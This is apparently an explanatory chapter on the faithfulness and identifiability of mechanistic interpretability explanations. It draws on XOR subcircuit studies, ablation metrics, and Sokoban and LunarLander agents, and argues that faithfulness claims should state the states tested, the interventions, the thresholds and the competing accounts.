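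The main example is the notice a US lender must send to state its principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, a common method, split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors. A notice with room for two reasons would then name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

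Their formula covers tests that change a model's input but not tests that change the model itself. The same choices still arise with neurons, as the Blackjack examples showed.

### Several accounts that pass the same test

Even if we choose one test, several accounts may pass it. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

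They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They define an explanation as an algorithm (what the network computes) and its location (which neurons compute it). They tried both of the usual ways of finding an explanation.

Some researchers first look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of each one.

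Others start with an algorithm and search for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. For XOR, the researchers tried only two algorithms. Both reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, each in several places in the network.

Two different circuits in one network can both reproduce its answers without error. Suppose a network computes XOR twice, in two separate halves, and adds the results. Either half gives the right answer alone, so either could be called "the circuit". Ablating one half changes no answers, so neither half is necessary. A researcher who found only the left half would have a circuit with no errors but would wrongly believe that the right half plays no part in the computation.

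XOR has only four inputs, which makes the test easy to pass. A yes-or-no function chosen at random would get all four right one time in 16. An account of the Blackjack network has to be right in 280 states, which rules out far more candidates. But larger networks also have far more candidates. The second hidden layer of the Blackjack network alone has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible subsets of neurons. The experiment with tiny networks can't show which effect is larger as networks grow.

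*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises the related concern that a simpler approximation of part of a network can reproduce that part's output through a different mechanism. Similarly, two programs can sort a list with different algorithms and return the same result, so the result doesn't reveal which algorithm was used.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, the most permissive of which is that explanations needn't be unique. An account is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or lets people control it, even if other accounts would do as well. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a Sokoban agent, but less so for someone who wants to know why it failed, because two such accounts may attribute the failure to different parts of the network.

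Méloux and colleagues found explanations that contradict one another even when they fixed the question and the way of simplifying the network. Many philosophers of science accept that one phenomenon can have several explanations because people ask different questions about it, but that doesn't remove the problem here, since the question was the same.

The remaining options are to adopt stricter criteria or to require an account to pass several different kinds of test. The Sokoban studies are an example of the second option. A probe that mixes channels and a set of single channels did almost equally well on box movement, so that score can't show which of them better describes where the plan is. Their results differed on agent movement, and the kernels then showed how the single channels connect.

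### Breaking ties between subcircuits

A series of blog posts from 2026 examined how far additional tests can narrow the choice. The researchers trained a tiny network on XOR and listed its subcircuits, which are versions of the network with some neurons and connections removed. Several answered all four inputs correctly. Adding noise to the inputs, or multiplying them by ten, didn't clearly separate the best two, which the researchers call 34 and 44.

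They then changed neurons inside the network. If a subcircuit is a good account, changing a neuron that it shares with the full network should affect both in the same way, and changing a neuron that it leaves out should affect the full network very little. The results depended on how far they pushed the neurons:

| Neuron changed | Within its normal range | Far outside its normal range |
|---|---|---|
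| Shared with the subcircuit | 34 follows the full network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits pass |
| Left out of the subcircuit | Both pass | All subcircuits fail |

Only the first of these four results helps to choose between 34 and 44, and the difference there is small. The researchers think that most subcircuits pass with extreme values because a neuron's output barely changes once its input is large enough, which makes very different subcircuits respond alike. The failures in the last cell may mean that the omitted neurons matter, or only that forcing neurons to values they never take breaks any network.

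The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats a whole subcircuit as one component and compares it with the rest of the network. Subcircuit 34 again did best, but several versions of it with the same neurons and different connections all received the same score. The additional tests therefore supported one set of neurons over others but did not show how those neurons work together.

Training also affected the comparison. In a network trained without noise, one subcircuit performed best on noisy inputs and another on larger inputs, so the best subcircuit depended on the choice of test states.

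### What a verdict has to name

A claim that an account is faithful therefore needs to say which states the researchers tested, what they changed, what they measured and how much error they allowed. "The path channels store the plan" leaves all of this out. A usable version would be:

On medium-difficulty levels, erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step reduces the share of levels solved by 57.6% (±2.8 points). Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduces it by 41.3%, and erasing the 37 other channels reduces it by 10.5%.

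This version is longer, but its limits are clearer. It doesn't cover easy levels or larger boards, and it doesn't rule out that other channels determine individual moves.

The intervention needs the most detailed description. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six ways ablation experiments often vary and shows that the scores of published circuits depend heavily on such choices. When a neuron is ablated, readers therefore need to know what value replaced its output, at which steps, and whether the rest of the network could recompute what was missing.

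Tolerance matters because most results fall between complete success and complete failure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises causal abstraction for giving only a yes or a no, although explanations can be partly right. A threshold turns a score into a verdict that depends on where the threshold is set. The agent-movement channels, which score 53.2% on the steering test, pass at a threshold of 50% but fail at 80%, while the box-movement channels pass at both. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the scores, and base it on what the account is for. Someone who wants to override the agent's next move in an emergency needs a score close to the 99.7% of the next-action channels, but a much lower score could still be good evidence that a channel has some influence.

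The verdict should also list the competing accounts. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims about a network's internals must disclose their identification assumptions, which let the evidence single out one account. For Sokoban, one such assumption is that the 21 unlabelled channels don't hold a second copy of the plan. Neuron 19 in the LunarLander network received a different formula in each version of the same paper. Choosing between the two formulas would require assuming that the sample contains enough landings on one leg to tell them apart. Once an assumption is stated, other researchers can see which experiment to run next.
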